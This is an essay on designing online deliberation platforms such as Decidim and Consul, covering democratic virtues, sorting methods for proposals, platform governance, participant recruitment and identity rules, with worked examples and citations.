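# Designing Online Deliberation for Democratic Virtues: Which Platform Rules and Sorting Methods Can Be Justified

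## What online deliberation is and what counts as a democratic virtue

Online deliberation is discussion of a public question on a website or app to inform a later decision. City councils, political parties and universities set up such discussions to collect ideas and objections before anyone votes. Madrid's city council has used the Consul platform for this since 2015, and residents posted 27,309 proposals on it up to 2019. Any proposal that wins support from one per cent of citizens goes to a binding public poll. Decidim, a platform maintained by developers in Barcelona, has over 3.5 million registered users in Brazil. Both figures come from Janssens and Van De Putte's *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026).

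A session usually starts with a broad question. Suppose a council posts "How would you improve your neighbourhood?" on its platform and leaves it open for six weeks. One resident proposes a weekly language class and explains who would teach it, what it would cost and why the area needs it. Another proposes more benches in the park. (Both examples come from Janssens and Van De Putte.) A neighbour clicks "like" on both proposals and asks under the first whether the library has a free room in the evenings. The resident who proposed the class checks with the library and rewrites the proposal. Each click is an approval, a recorded expression of support. People may approve as many proposals as they want, including some they would accept only as part of a compromise. After the six weeks, council staff may take a shortlist to a committee meeting or put it to a vote.

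Deliberation differs from voting in that nobody decides anything during those six weeks. Voters choose among fixed options, while participants in the session develop the options and can change their minds about them before a vote. Approving a proposal resembles voting, but it binds no one, and the same person can also approve a rival proposal.

The resemblance to social media is closer, since people post, reply and click "like" in both places. However, social media companies mostly use recommender systems, which pick items for each user based on that user's past clicks and views, and they mostly do so for commercial ends. A deliberation platform exists to serve a public decision, and it normally arranges proposals without tailoring the order to each visitor. This distinction is not strict, because some platforms, such as Polis and Make.org, show different people different small selections.

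Organisers also compare platforms with the town hall meeting. Tech Policy Press' *Advancing Democracy as a Digital Public Service* describes Engaged California, a state programme in which people in Los Angeles deliberated online about recovery from the recent wildfires. A public meeting of fifty people can run for hours without everyone getting to speak, whereas people read much faster than they listen. This suggests that more people can be heard online, but it doesn't establish that what they write to one another amounts to deliberation.

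### Why anyone values deliberation

*Enhancing Deliberation with Digital Democratic Innovations* (Mikhaylovskaya, 2024) defines deliberation broadly as non-coercive communication that encourages people to reflect on their values, preferences and interests. Participants have to engage with each other's arguments and respond respectfully, so a collection of varied opinions is not enough. Deliberation is meant to expose people to perspectives they would otherwise miss, let them test their own views against those perspectives, and help them reach a better-informed decision together.

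Motivated reasoning is a well-known reason to doubt that deliberation leads participants to one right answer. Psychologists find that people's interests and identities steer their reasoning, so they draw different conclusions even after hearing the same arguments. Mikhaylovskaya, following Jane Mansbridge and colleagues, responds with a more modest aim, which is that participants justify their positions to each other and may settle on a compromise. O'Flynn and Setälä object that compromise gives up the goal of finding an answer everyone could reasonably accept, though by Mikhaylovskaya's account they also see the case for the more modest aim.

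Cass Sunstein raised the other doubt, arguing that group discussion of a heated issue can push people further apart as they defend themselves. Mikhaylovskaya replies that this applies only where the discussion falls short of deliberative standards, and points to deliberative polls, which did not polarise their participants. The first part of the reply is weak, because if any discussion that polarises people fails to count as deliberation, no evidence could show that deliberation polarises. The polls are the stronger part, but they use a recruited sample, moderators and balanced briefing papers, and an open city website often has none of these. Their good results come from carefully arranged deliberation and are poor grounds for expecting the same from a comment box.

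### Inclusion, reflection and dialogue

The political philosopher Philip Pettit noticed that theorists who disagree about how far democracy should extend agree rather closely on how to organise it. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, sums up their agreement in three constraints: a democratic procedure should be inclusive, judgmental and dialogical. Janssens and Van De Putte argue that a procedure needs these properties to produce legitimate decisions, but allow that they may not be enough. They also change the constraints in ways that matter for a platform.

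Pettit uses "inclusive" to mean that all members have an equal right to vote on the group's common questions, and that decisions require less than unanimity, since a group that required unanimity could hardly ever decide. This definition barely applies to deliberation, when no one votes. A council could give every adult an equal vote after hearing only from homeowners. Janssens and Van De Putte therefore widen the constraint to the active participation of everyone the decision affects. Inclusion in this wider sense means that everyone affected can take part and has a fair chance of being heard. They conclude that the size of a group, which matters in a final vote, should not matter during deliberation, and that a minority should get as good a hearing as the majority.

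In Pettit's version, the judgmental constraint, which corresponds to reflection, requires people to reason before they vote, and to reason about what is good for the group as a whole. A resident who approves the benches because one would stand outside her own door expresses a preference, whereas she makes a judgement if she approves them because older neighbours cannot get to the shops without a rest. Janssens and Van De Putte emphasise arguments and a critical, open-minded attitude to one's own views, while Mikhaylovskaya's more modest ideal allows people to bring self-interest openly into the discussion. All these versions ask participants to examine their own views in the light of reasons and other perspectives, which requires that they first encounter those perspectives.

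Dialogue requires people to do this examining with each other. Pettit's constraint rules out a plebiscite in which each citizen thinks hard in private and then votes. The exchange has to be open, so that everyone can get a hearing, and unforced, so that nobody is afraid to speak. It can take place in many scattered conversations instead of one assembly, which suits a website. Janssens and Van De Putte add that dialogue should aim at mutual understanding, or at least at what theorists call meta-agreement, where people agree on what the problem is, which options are feasible and which values bear on it, even though they rank the values differently. A session that collected five thousand approvals and no replies would not meet the requirement of dialogue, however many residents took part and however long each of them had thought.

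### Two reasons that look to results

The case for deliberation so far is procedural, meaning that this way of deciding has value in itself. Janssens and Van De Putte distinguish this from two instrumental arguments, which are based on deliberation's effects. The first is that deliberation improves decisions. During the discussion phase, this depends on the quality of the proposals, meaning whether they are realistic, balanced and consistent with the known facts. The neighbour who asked about the library room helped a little with this. The second is that deliberation increases perceived legitimacy, the degree to which the people affected regard a decision as rightful. People who see a decision as rightful may be readier to accept it, even when they wanted something else.

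These arguments give participants less protection than the procedural ones do. Shutting night-shift workers out of the discussion wrongs them even if the benches end up in exactly the right places, but the argument from better decisions gives no reason to include them in that case. If five town planners in a closed room wrote better proposals than the residents did, it would be an argument for leaving the work to the planners. Perceived legitimacy is an even weaker reason on its own, because a council could raise it with an attractive website and a courteous thank-you message while ignoring everything that residents wrote. It is worth having when people have good reason for their confidence.

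### Virtues of procedures

Philosophers use the word "virtue" for qualities of procedures, such as inclusion, and for traits of people, such as honesty or courage. This double usage is well established (John Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions), but it invites confusion because the two kinds of virtue call for different evidence and different remedies.

The clearest argument for attending to procedures began as a reply to Miranda Fricker. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker described testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her main remedy was a virtue of individual hearers, who should learn to notice the prejudice and correct for it. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, agrees that this virtue is important but argues that it is not enough, because millions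 of small exchanges add up to effects that no single participant controls. Biases that even a conscientious person struggles to correct may be easier to counter with good principles for the whole system by which a society gathers and assesses testimony.

Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, lists three areas where Anderson thinks individual virtue will be ineffective or even counterproductive: unequal access to the markers of credibility, favouritism towards one's own group, and "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who talk to each other a lot to converge on one picture of the world. In each of them the individual may be doing nothing wrong. Readers of the neighbourhood platform, for example, could innocently take fluent prose as a sign that somebody has thought a proposal through. As a result, residents with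 little schooling, or with another first language, would get less attention for equally good ideas. Telling each reader to be fairer would do little, since none of them sees the combined effect, but a helper who edits drafts for anyone who asks might do more.

Christman accepts all this but warns that structural remedies need people who see their point. His example is affirmative action in the United States, where many white citizens did not share the motive behind the policy, and their resentment weakened it. He suspects that rules that have lost all connection to people's own sense of fairness are ineffective and arguably illegitimate. So if a council wrote perfect rules but ignored its users' attitudes, the rules would probably fail too.

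Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, argues that an institutional structure cannot literally have virtues or vices. She distinguishes three things we might be talking about when we praise a jury: the individual jurors, the jury acting as a body, and trial by jury as a structure. The structure is a set of procedures that people carry out. It is not an agent and has no will, so it can earn neither credit nor blame. On this view, "a virtue of a procedure" is a loose expression for a property that makes a way of deciding more democratic, and any praise belongs to the people who wrote the rules or who run them. The expression is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that a fair website has fair-minded users. Fricker also concludes that encouraging virtue and discouraging vice must be a fundamental criterion of a good institutional structure.

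Fricker's cases show how far a group and its members can differ. Reza Lahroodi, whom she cites, imagines a church committee whose members are each open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they sit together, because each fears how the others or the authorities will react. Fricker imagines a debating society full of prejudiced people whose prejudices happen to cancel out, so that the debate as a whole is neutral. She denies that this society has the virtue of fair-mindedness, since it reached neutrality by luck. For a group to have a virtue as a group, all its members must commit themselves together to a good end, and the group must then reliably achieve it. Members may go along with the commitment without caring much about it in private, but if even one does not go along, the group strictly speaking lacks the virtue. A team of moderators could meet these conditions, but several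 thousand strangers who each visit a city website for ten minutes probably could not. On a large platform, the virtues would therefore have to belong to the rules or to the individual participants.

A group can reason badly even when every member reasons well, as Pettit shows with an example. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. All agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would work.

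| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, but majorities hold that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the company should not buy it. The three can let their votes on the two reasons decide the matter and accept a sacrifice that most of them reject, or they can vote on the conclusion and accept that their views as a group are inconsistent. More careful thought by A, B or C will not remove this choice, which only a rule about what to vote on can settle.

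### Virtues of persons

A virtue of a person is a disposition that she keeps from one discussion to the next. In *Developing Group-Deliberative Virtues*, Aikin and Clanton (2010) argue that groups can reach better results by deliberating than individuals do by inquiring alone, but only if the groups' members have the right dispositions. They list eight: deliberative wit, friendliness, empathy, charity, temperance, courage, sincerity and humility. Following Aristotle, they treat each virtue as a mean between two vices. Courage on a neighbourhood platform would then lie between keeping quiet about an unpopular objection and starting an argument under every post. These dispositions help a group make its current decision, and Aikin and Clanton think they also improve the conditions for the next one.

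For a long time, theorists of deliberative democracy largely avoided the virtues. *Reconstructing the Virtues* (Barker) explains why. These theorists hoped to derive legitimacy from fair procedures, without prior agreement about the good life. The virtues came from traditions in which citizens were supposed to share such an agreement, and Jürgen Habermas, the most influential of these theorists, thought that relying on it would settle the outcome before the discussion began. Virtues are also habits formed within particular cultures, which may be irrational or coercive. Greek city-states used the language of excellence partly to distinguish free citizens from slaves and barbarians, and standards of "good" political speech can still press minorities to talk like the elite.

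Barker rebuilds the classical virtues instead of importing them. He takes justice, judgement, courage and moderation, chosen deliberately for their strong ties to the older tradition, and recasts them so that they leave room for substantive disagreement and draw their value from what they contribute to communication. He thinks that if these four can be recast, nobody can dismiss the virtues as a whole. That may be a little hasty, since success with four virtues does not show that others can be recast too. But his requirement that virtues leave room for disagreement is useful for a public body, which should be wary of trying to improve its citizens' characters. Willingness to hear a neighbour out meets the requirement because it favours no particular answer to the council's question, whereas enthusiasm for cycling fails it, even if council officials all believe that cycling makes people better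 citizens.

Mikhaylovskaya and Rouméas (2025), in *Nurturing Virtues with Digital Democratic Innovations*, apply this line of thought to online platforms. They observe that researchers have worked hard to make platforms deliberative, inclusive and representative, but have paid little attention to how platforms might improve their users' character. They argue that cultivating democratic virtues should play a more central role in digital participation, and see a platform as both a way to make decisions and an opportunity for people to become better citizens. They divide these virtues into epistemic ones, which concern how a person forms her beliefs, and moral ones, which concern how she treats others. Their earlier conference abstract pairs an example of each with a design feature: open-mindedness with AI discussion prompts, and empathy with a space for personal stories. Mikhaylovskaya's dissertation,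 *Strengthening Democracy with Digital Innovations* (2025), adds critical thinking and a commitment to equality.

This is a claim about what designers should aim at, and it does not establish that any platform has made anyone more open-minded. Mikhaylovskaya had already written that well-designed deliberation makes participants more respectful and more open to other views, especially when the practice is continuous. A six-week consultation that most residents visit once is far from continuous. Astola, Bland and Alfano (2024) also ask, in *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them*, whether a trait that is good in one person can be bad for a group in which too many share it. For example, if every resident humbly deferred to whoever seemed better informed, a mistaken costing for the benches might go through unquestioned.

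### When the two come apart

In the neighbourhood session, the council could write admirable rules that have the virtue of inclusion, at least as far as rules can supply it, and still leave residents no wiser. Anyone who lives or works in the area could post in any language, with translation. The site could give every proposal the same chance of appearing at the top and a space for replies. Several thousand people might then log in, approve whatever would benefit their own street, and leave without reading a stranger's reasons, even though they had every opportunity to do so.

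Now suppose instead that the forty residents who take part are open-minded. They read everything on the site, ask each other questions, and several change their minds about the benches. But the platform accepts posts only in the official language, a rule the council adopted to save on moderation, without meaning any harm. Fricker's *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* gives a similar example, a minimum height for entry to a profession, which excludes members of shorter ethnic groups even if no one involved is prejudiced against them. The forty would have listened with sympathy to a proposal for a weekly language class, but the people who needed the class could not post it.

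## How to justify a design choice by a virtue, and how this differs from a technical evaluation

A resident who objects that the council's official-language rule shuts out the people who need a language class is appealing to inclusion, but the name of a virtue does not tell a programmer what to build. To justify a different rule, she has to supply five things:

1. A virtue. Hers is inclusion.
2. A requirement that follows from the virtue. Residents who do not write the official language must be able to post proposals that their neighbours can read.
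3. A rule that meets the requirement. The site automatically translates every post into each reader's own language.
4. The factual assumption that links the rule to its effect. The translations are good enough for readers to take a translated proposal as seriously as any other.
5. The evidence that would defeat the claim. If translated proposals drew far fewer replies than comparable proposals written in the official language, the rule would not be doing what she said it would.

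An argument can go wrong at any of these points. People who agree on the virtue may derive different requirements from it. Meylan-Stevenson, Hawes and Ryan (2024), in *Democracy Online*, draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between external and internal exclusion. In external exclusion, some groups hardly take part. In internal exclusion, they take part, but others discount what they say because it is not in the preferred style. Automatic translation deals with external exclusion, but people may still discount a clumsily translated proposal. A council worried about this would need a further requirement and probably a human editor.

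A requirement can also exist for years without any rule that puts it into practice. Barcelona's old regulations allowed residents to register citizen initiatives, but nobody registered one in twenty years because the administration had no procedure for it. Residents could exercise the right only by going to court, so it was of little use to most of them. Barandiaran, Calleja-López and colleagues (2024), in *Decidim, a Technopolitical Network for Participatory Democracy*, report that residents have registered sixteen initiatives since the city opened its Decidim site in 2016. The site may not be the only cause, since a political movement committed to participation had also come to power in the city.

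Designers most often leave out the factual assumption. Janssens and Van De Putte state theirs when they argue for a sorting method, which is a rule that uses the information on a platform to order its proposals. They argue that inclusion requires an equal hearing for minorities, and they favour a coverage order, which gives as many people as possible at least one proposal they approve near the top of the list. This argument holds only if a proposal's position affects how much attention it gets. They admit that nobody has tested this systematically for sorting methods on deliberation platforms, and rely on studies of search engines, where most people look no further than the first page of results. If residents browsed a council's site differently, for example by searching for their own street, the case for a coverage order would be much weaker.

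Stating in advance what would defeat the claim keeps it open to evidence. The first part of the reply to Sunstein was not open in this way. If a council says "our site is inclusive" but can think of no result that would make it withdraw the statement, residents learn little from it.

### What a technical evaluation takes as given

A technical evaluation begins with a target that somebody has already chosen, such as faster pages, more accurate translation or more activity. The evaluator measures how well a feature meets the target compared with the alternatives. She can do this well without asking whether the target is worth meeting.

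In an invented example, a neighbourhood site holds 200 proposals, and 1,000 residents each visit once and open about eleven of them. The council compares a shuffled order, different for each visitor, with a popularity order, which puts the proposals with the most approvals first.

| | Shuffled order | Popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per visit | 4 | 5 |
| Approvals in total | 4,000 | 5,000 |
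| Proposals seen by at least 50 people | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Visitors open proposals about 11,000 times under either order, an average of 55 readers per proposal. Shuffling spreads the readers fairly evenly, so most proposals end up close to the average and get more than fifty. Under the popularity order, readers concentrate on the proposals at the top, and 140 proposals get fewer than fifty.

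If the council has asked its technical team to raise approvals per visit, the team should recommend the popularity order, which yields 25 per cent more. This recommendation follows from the target, and the target is reasonable, since people who find proposals they like may come back.

Someone who starts from inclusion reaches the opposite conclusion, that the council should not use the popularity order while discussion continues. She might require that at least fifty residents see each proposal before approvals affect its position. The shuffled order fails this test for 40 proposals and the popularity order for 140. Under the popularity order the failure is likely to last, because a proposal that nobody sees cannot collect the approvals it needs to move up.

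The technical result cannot replace the argument from inclusion. Approvals may have risen because visitors found better proposals, because they copied the crowd, or because the largest group of residents found its favourites sooner. Even if the proposals at the top are better, a rise from four approvals to five, or to nine, does not help an author whose proposal only a dozen people saw.

But the argument from inclusion also depends on measurement. Without a count of readers, nobody would know that the share had fallen to 30 per cent. Further counting could overturn the conclusion. If most of the 140 neglected proposals were near-copies of the popular ones, the residents behind them would already have had a hearing. And if the shuffled list were so tedious that only 100 people came, each proposal would have only five or six readers, so shuffling would do little for inclusion. A council that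 has both results can look for an order that first gives each proposal its fifty readers and only then takes approvals into account.

### Why efficiency and satisfaction rank lower

On most large platforms, nobody chose the target with democracy in mind. In *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out that unlimited commenting lets a few people crowd out the rest, reply buttons make it easy to start a quarrel, and accounts with large followings gain still more attention. They write that such choices "reflect engineering decisions, not democratic values". Notifications and endless scrolling help companies sell advertising by keeping people on a site, but they discourage reflection.

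Calling these "engineering decisions" is slightly generous, since by their own account the companies were pursuing a value, revenue. The charge also fits social media better than purpose-built sites. Enríquez and colleagues praise Polis, Decidim and similar platforms for features such as limits on how often one person may comment. Even so, Janssens and Van De Putte seldom found an explicit reason for the sorting methods used on purpose-built platforms.

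Enríquez and colleagues propose four principles for the use of AI on deliberation platforms. First, AI should preserve agency and autonomy, so that people make up their own minds without being manipulated or pressed towards a conclusion. Second, it should encourage mutual respect, for instance by suggesting a rewording of an insult that keeps the disagreement. Third, equality and inclusiveness require that everyone can contribute and be heard, whatever their language or literacy, and that no person, bot or elite group dominates. Fourth, AI should augment active citizenship rather than replace it. Software may help residents find information or put their views into words, but the residents should do the deliberating themselves.

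They also consider other candidates and argue that these serve the four principles but cannot replace them. Transparency helps people choose freely, but the operator of a manipulative system could openly describe its methods and keep manipulating people. Accountability is a way to enforce commitments, but it does not determine which commitments to enforce.

They object to efficiency because deliberation is slow by nature. People need time to understand an unfamiliar view and revise their own, and a designer who compresses that work loses the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable. AI may therefore help people find a planning document faster, but it should not rush their thinking about it. User satisfaction is suspect because people often prefer agreement to challenge. Enríquez and colleagues report experiments in which participants judged a chatbot that agreed with them to be unbiased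 and one that disagreed to be biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. A team that tuned its software to such ratings would end up with software that flatters its users.

The argument about satisfaction is convincing because it gives evidence that the measure is misleading. The argument about efficiency needs more care. Shift workers and working parents lack time, as Enríquez and colleagues point out when they discuss town halls, so saving participants' time can be a way of including them. Engagement and good discussion can also go together. Enríquez and colleagues cite a field experiment by Wajeeha Ahmad, who found that high-quality conversations keep people taking part in online forums.

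Enríquez and colleagues also call their principles necessary and sufficient, which is more than they show. The principles can conflict, and the paper does not rank them. For example, a filter that flags rough language to promote respect may disproportionately affect people who always talk that way, which would reduce equality.

### From six criteria to twelve features

*Design Principles for Online Platforms Fostering Deliberative Political Discourse* (Vebrova, Petrosyan and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to what a programmer needs. The researchers reviewed the literature on deliberation, drew six criteria of success from twenty articles, and derived from those criteria twelve design principles, each pairing a feature with something it should make possible for users.

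| Criterion | Articles that discuss it (of 20) | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Political privacy | 9 | Verified accounts under pseudonyms, with monitoring for misconduct; operator access only to strictly necessary personal data |
| Discursive diversity | 18 | An automatic scan of each forum for polarisation |
| Availability of information | 15 | No automatic matching of content to users; automatic translation |
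| Reciprocity | 10 | Threaded comments with easy quotation; summaries and definitions that users edit together |
| Reflexivity | 9 | An optional split of each comment into fact and interpretation; a button for "this changed my mind" |
| Perceived impact | 10 | A public record of politicians' engagement; structured reports for decision-makers; view counts and sharing for comments |

Discursive diversity, reflexivity and reciprocity correspond roughly to inclusion, reflection and dialogue. Perceived impact fits less well with them, because a council can make people believe they have influence without giving them any, just as it can seem legitimate without being so. Vebrova and colleagues partly guard against this by asking that users be able to follow what politicians did after a discussion. Enríquez and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately rank the conditions for good deliberation above how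 users feel about it.

The twelve principles link virtues to rules, but most come without a test of the assumptions behind those links. One example is a button that readers click to declare that a comment changed their mind. Vebrova and colleagues would let commenters who sway many readers display this as a badge of honour, and they expect the number of clicks to be a good indicator of how deliberative the forum is. This assumes that people click when they have been persuaded, but once a badge depends on the clicks, friends have a reason to click for one another. A council could check the assumption by surveying a sample of residents before and after a discussion and comparing the changes in their opinions with the clicks. Vebrova and colleagues leave tests on a prototype to later research.

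The two papers give conflicting advice on replies. Vebrova and colleagues want threaded comments, and cite a study by Pablo Aragón and colleagues in which a switch from a flat list to a branching display led to more interaction and deeper argument. Enríquez and colleagues associate reply buttons with flame wars and approve of platforms that disable direct replies. Part of this dispute is a factual one about how strangers behave when they can answer each other, which may well differ between a national argument about immigration and a discussion of park benches. The rest is about whether civility or dialogue should take priority. A site without replies may be more civil, but it loses a good deal of dialogue, and counting insults cannot show whether the gain in civility justifies that loss.

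### Is the contrast too sharp?

A critic could object that technical evaluation is never free of values. Whoever measures approvals per visit has decided that a good visit is one in which people find things they like. Counting the proposals with at least fifty readers also involves value judgments, because someone had to set the threshold and decide to count proposals rather than residents.

Formal conditions of fairness make the objection harder to dismiss. Justified representation, for example, requires that in every large enough group whose members all approve the same item, at least one member approves something in the selected set. Proving that an algorithm always satisfies this condition is technical work. But the condition also reflects a view about how a fair selection should treat groups, so it seems to belong to both technical evaluation and justification by a virtue.

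The selection of members for citizens' assemblies shows that such a condition can depend on political choices. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, describe an algorithm by Bailey Flanigan and colleagues that fills demographic quotas while keeping everyone's chance of selection as equal as possible. This gives "fair" an exact meaning, but only after the organisers have decided which categories get quotas. Ohren and colleagues object that organisers often present selection as a neutral technical step when it involves political decisions like this one. They cite the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly, where an algorithm excluded participants from Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness, although these states are among those most affected by climate change. Better code could not settle whether this was fair, because that depends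 on what fairness means. Giving every person on earth an equal chance will usually leave small island populations with no members, which is a serious failure if fairness means a voice for those with most at stake.

Efficiency is also a value. Ohren and colleagues use a framework by the political scientist Graham Smith, who counts inclusiveness, popular control, considered judgement and transparency as democratic goods, and efficiency and transferability as institutional goods. Both institutional goods are legitimate reasons for a design choice, since an efficient process spares citizens and officials unnecessary work and a transferable one can help other towns.

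The objection therefore defeats the idea that technical evaluation deals in facts while justification deals in values. The two still differ in what is open to challenge. In a technical evaluation, we take the target as fixed and compare how well different features meet it. To justify a feature by a virtue, we must also defend the target, which may turn out to be the wrong one. The same result can serve both purposes. A proof that an algorithm satisfies justified representation completes the technical task, but it is only part of a justification, which also needs an argument that this is the guarantee residents should have.

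### Who is owed a reason, and who should decide

In the invented example, the council owes a justification first to the people who wrote the 140 proposals that few people saw. It also owes one to residents who never visit the site but will live with whatever the council builds. Owing people a justification is different from letting them decide, and somebody has to set the rules.

Janssens and Van De Putte distinguish three groups who could choose a method: the developers who write the software, the hosts who run a site with it (usually a city or a party), and the users. They leave open who should choose, but insist that hosts or users who are given the choice must understand what a method presupposes and what it does in practice.

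Developers can protect participants from the host. Decidim's developers, for example, prevented site administrators from editing or deleting proposals so that no city could quietly censor its residents. Hosts have an interest in how discussions turn out, and Vebrova and colleagues warn that a public body might steer a debate by making some content easier to find. But an elected council answers to local voters, unlike a programmer in another country.

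The case for letting participants decide the design is that they will have to speak under the conditions it sets. Ohren and colleagues cite Nardine Alnemr's argument that design imposed by experts weakens the democratic potential of citizens' forums, because it leaves citizens out of setting the conditions for deliberation. Letting each user re-sort her own list does little to meet this concern. She can choose what she reads, but how visible her own proposal is depends on the order that everyone else sees, which is largely set by the default, and participants can influence the default only by deciding together.

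Decidim has gone further than most in trying to arrange this. Barandiaran and colleagues, who helped to build it, hold that every technical decision about the software has political implications. They defend its default random order by saying that it gives all proposals the same opportunity to appear at the top. They also deny that the aim is to maximise active users, and say that some democratic work has to be slow or even boring.

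In November 2016 Barcelona invited its residents to use the platform to help redesign it. More than 450 people took part and made 99 proposals. The city accepted 49 of them, including better privacy and a space for citizen initiatives. The community that grew out of this, Metadecidim, had about 5,000 registered participants by June 2023.

Anyone in the community can propose a new feature, and others can comment on it and endorse it, but the decision is not made by endorsements. It is made by a product team drawn from the city, a consortium of Catalan municipalities and the Decidim Association, the non-profit that governs the project. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the team asks how many Decidim sites want the feature, what kinds of communities those sites serve, whether the feature fits the project's social contract (its founding democratic principles), and whether anyone can pay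 to build and maintain it. There is a good case for not simply counting endorsements, since the people who endorse software features are unlikely to resemble the people who use a city's website. But this gives a small team a great deal of discretion, which makes its reasons more important.

The right to propose is also much wider than the right to decide. According to Decidim's *Organization chart*, anyone can join the community and help improve the software, but only members of the Association decide how to govern the project. They form its General Assembly and elect a Coordination Committee, which oversees a paid Technical Office. Decidim's *Institutional and organizational information* lists seven permanent employees in August 2025. Under Decidim's *Internal regulation draft*, the Technical Office would propose between three and ten strategic priorities, any registered user could add more,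 and only Association members would vote, with up to five votes each. The Technical Office would then select the priorities "based on the results", which gives the staff some discretion because the draft does not plainly require them to choose the proposals with the most votes.

Decidim (2025) put the first four texts of the regulation to a vote at an online General Assembly in June 2025. Barcelona City Council counts more than 400 active Decidim sites in 20 countries, but the meeting's page lists only 18 attendees. That figure is not the turnout, because members could also vote after the meeting, but it is a small gathering for such widely used software.

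Funders have influence too. Slides from Decidim describe a planned agreement with Catalan institutions that would bring in about 250,000 euros a year in public grants, and the possibility of giving more governments a part in running the project. This would make the software more financially secure and strengthen the hosts, but residents would gain only as far as their governments spoke for them.

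Other platforms could copy one rule in the draft regulation without adopting the rest of the structure. Association members may propose amendments to the regulation, and every proposal, accepted or rejected, must receive a public answer on Metadecidim. If the rule also covered features and defaults, a Helsinki resident who disliked the shuffled list on her city's site could propose another order and, if the team rejected it, read why. She would still have to join the Association to vote on the project's priorities.

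## Setting who may speak, under what name, for how long and in what tone

The Helsinki resident can object to the shuffled list because she is already on the site. Whether people like her get that far depends partly on earlier choices about whom the council admits, what names participants use, how much they may say and to whom, and what tone the moderators accept.

### Who gets in

Anyone can register under an open call. In a lottery, organisers draw names from the population and invite those people, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex or education. Organisers can justify either method by appealing to inclusion, because an open call lets everyone affected take part and a lottery reaches people who would never have volunteered.

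The main drawback of an open call is that volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the public. Mikhaylovskaya expects that, without special recruitment, most of them will be educated people who are already active in politics. The digital divide makes this worse, since some people lack a computer or a good connection, and others, often older people, lack digital skills. In *Inclusivity in Online Direct Participation Platforms* (2022), van den Berg found no evidence for the common claim that a city's website attracts a wider crowd than its town hall does.

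Unequal registration can turn a local majority into a minority online. Suppose a neighbourhood has 5,500 adult tenants and 4,500 adult homeowners, and 4 per cent of the tenants and 12 per cent of the owners register on the council's site. The site then has 220 tenants and 540 owners, so tenants make up 29 per cent of its users but 55 per cent of the neighbourhood. A proposal that every tenant supports and every owner opposes would fail online but win a local vote with full turnout. Small groups can also be overrepresented. If 120 of the 760 users belong to a cycling club with 300 local members, the club makes up 16 per cent of the site's users but 3 per cent of the neighbourhood.

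A council that wants to give minorities a good hearing therefore has to be careful about which minorities it means. Any rule that works from approvals can protect only groups with members on the site, because an absent group has no approvals to count, and no sorting method can make up for that. The tenants may get a fairly good hearing, since a group's size should not affect its hearing during deliberation, and 220 people are enough to make a case.

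In 2019, The Hague let the Duinoord neighbourhood decide how to spend 30,000 euros on local improvements. The municipality took unusual care over the open call, writing to every household, putting up posters in the main shopping street and accepting proposals on paper at set hours. Anyone could propose a project, even from outside the neighbourhood. Proposals with at least 25 likes went to officials for a feasibility check, and 21 of the 54 proposals got through. The municipality then sent every household a second letter with a voting code, and residents aged 18 or over divided the money among the remaining projects.

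The letters led far more people to vote than to join the discussion. Of the 6,066 adults in Duinoord, 1,453 voted, or 24 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent of registered voters in a similar online vote in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, in 2006. Only 64 people wrote a comment, and two of them wrote 41 of the 149 comments.

The paper route helped at least one resident, an 83-year-old man whose project received 273 votes after a civil servant put it online. It is harder to say whether the participants as a whole resembled the neighbourhood, because nobody had data on the proposers' backgrounds. The signs of diversity are indirect. For example, a member of the neighbourhood council had never heard of many of the people who took part.

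A lottery deals with self-selection more directly, but it excludes most people. According to *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of 85 publications on the design of platforms for mass deliberation, deliberations among people chosen by lot usually have several hundred participants at most. The review cites James Fishkin, a leading advocate of deliberation by random samples, who worries that everyone else will remain inattentive to the issue. It also cites Mark Klein's work on the "long tail" of ideas, which suggests that a small sample will miss some useful ideas because many of them occur to only a few people.

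A lottery does not remove the digital divide either, since someone without an internet connection cannot take up an online seat. But the organisers of a lottery know whom they have invited and can help those people attend, whereas the organisers of an open call do not know who is missing. Davies and Chandler note in *Online Deliberation Design* (2011) that some organisers have given participants computers and internet access.

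The two methods also work in sequence. *Combining online and offline participatory processes for local policymaking* examines three Dutch cases in which an online stage for the wider public came before intensive deliberation by a small group. This looks like the best justified arrangement for the neighbourhood session. The open call would collect proposals from anyone, and thirty residents chosen by lot could then read them and ask whose needs the proposals left out.

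### Which name to use

Debates about names online usually contrast anonymity with real names. Critics of anonymity say it lets people abuse others without consequences, while defenders say it lets people voice unpopular opinions they would otherwise hide. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) instead considers whether a name lasts, so that its owner builds a reputation on the site, and whether it connects what she writes there to the rest of her life, where her family and employer may see it.

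| Identity rule | Does the name last? | Does it connect to the rest of life? | When the Huffington Post used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway names | No | No | Until December 2013 |
| Lasting pseudonyms | Yes | No | December 2013 to June 2014 |
| Real names | Yes | Yes | From June 2014 |

The Huffington Post, an American news site, used all three rules in turn. At first, readers could comment under any name and easily switch to another, and trolls ran several accounts at once. The site then made new users verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still choose the name other readers saw. Six months later, it moved its comments to Facebook's system, which displayed people's Facebook names and pictures.

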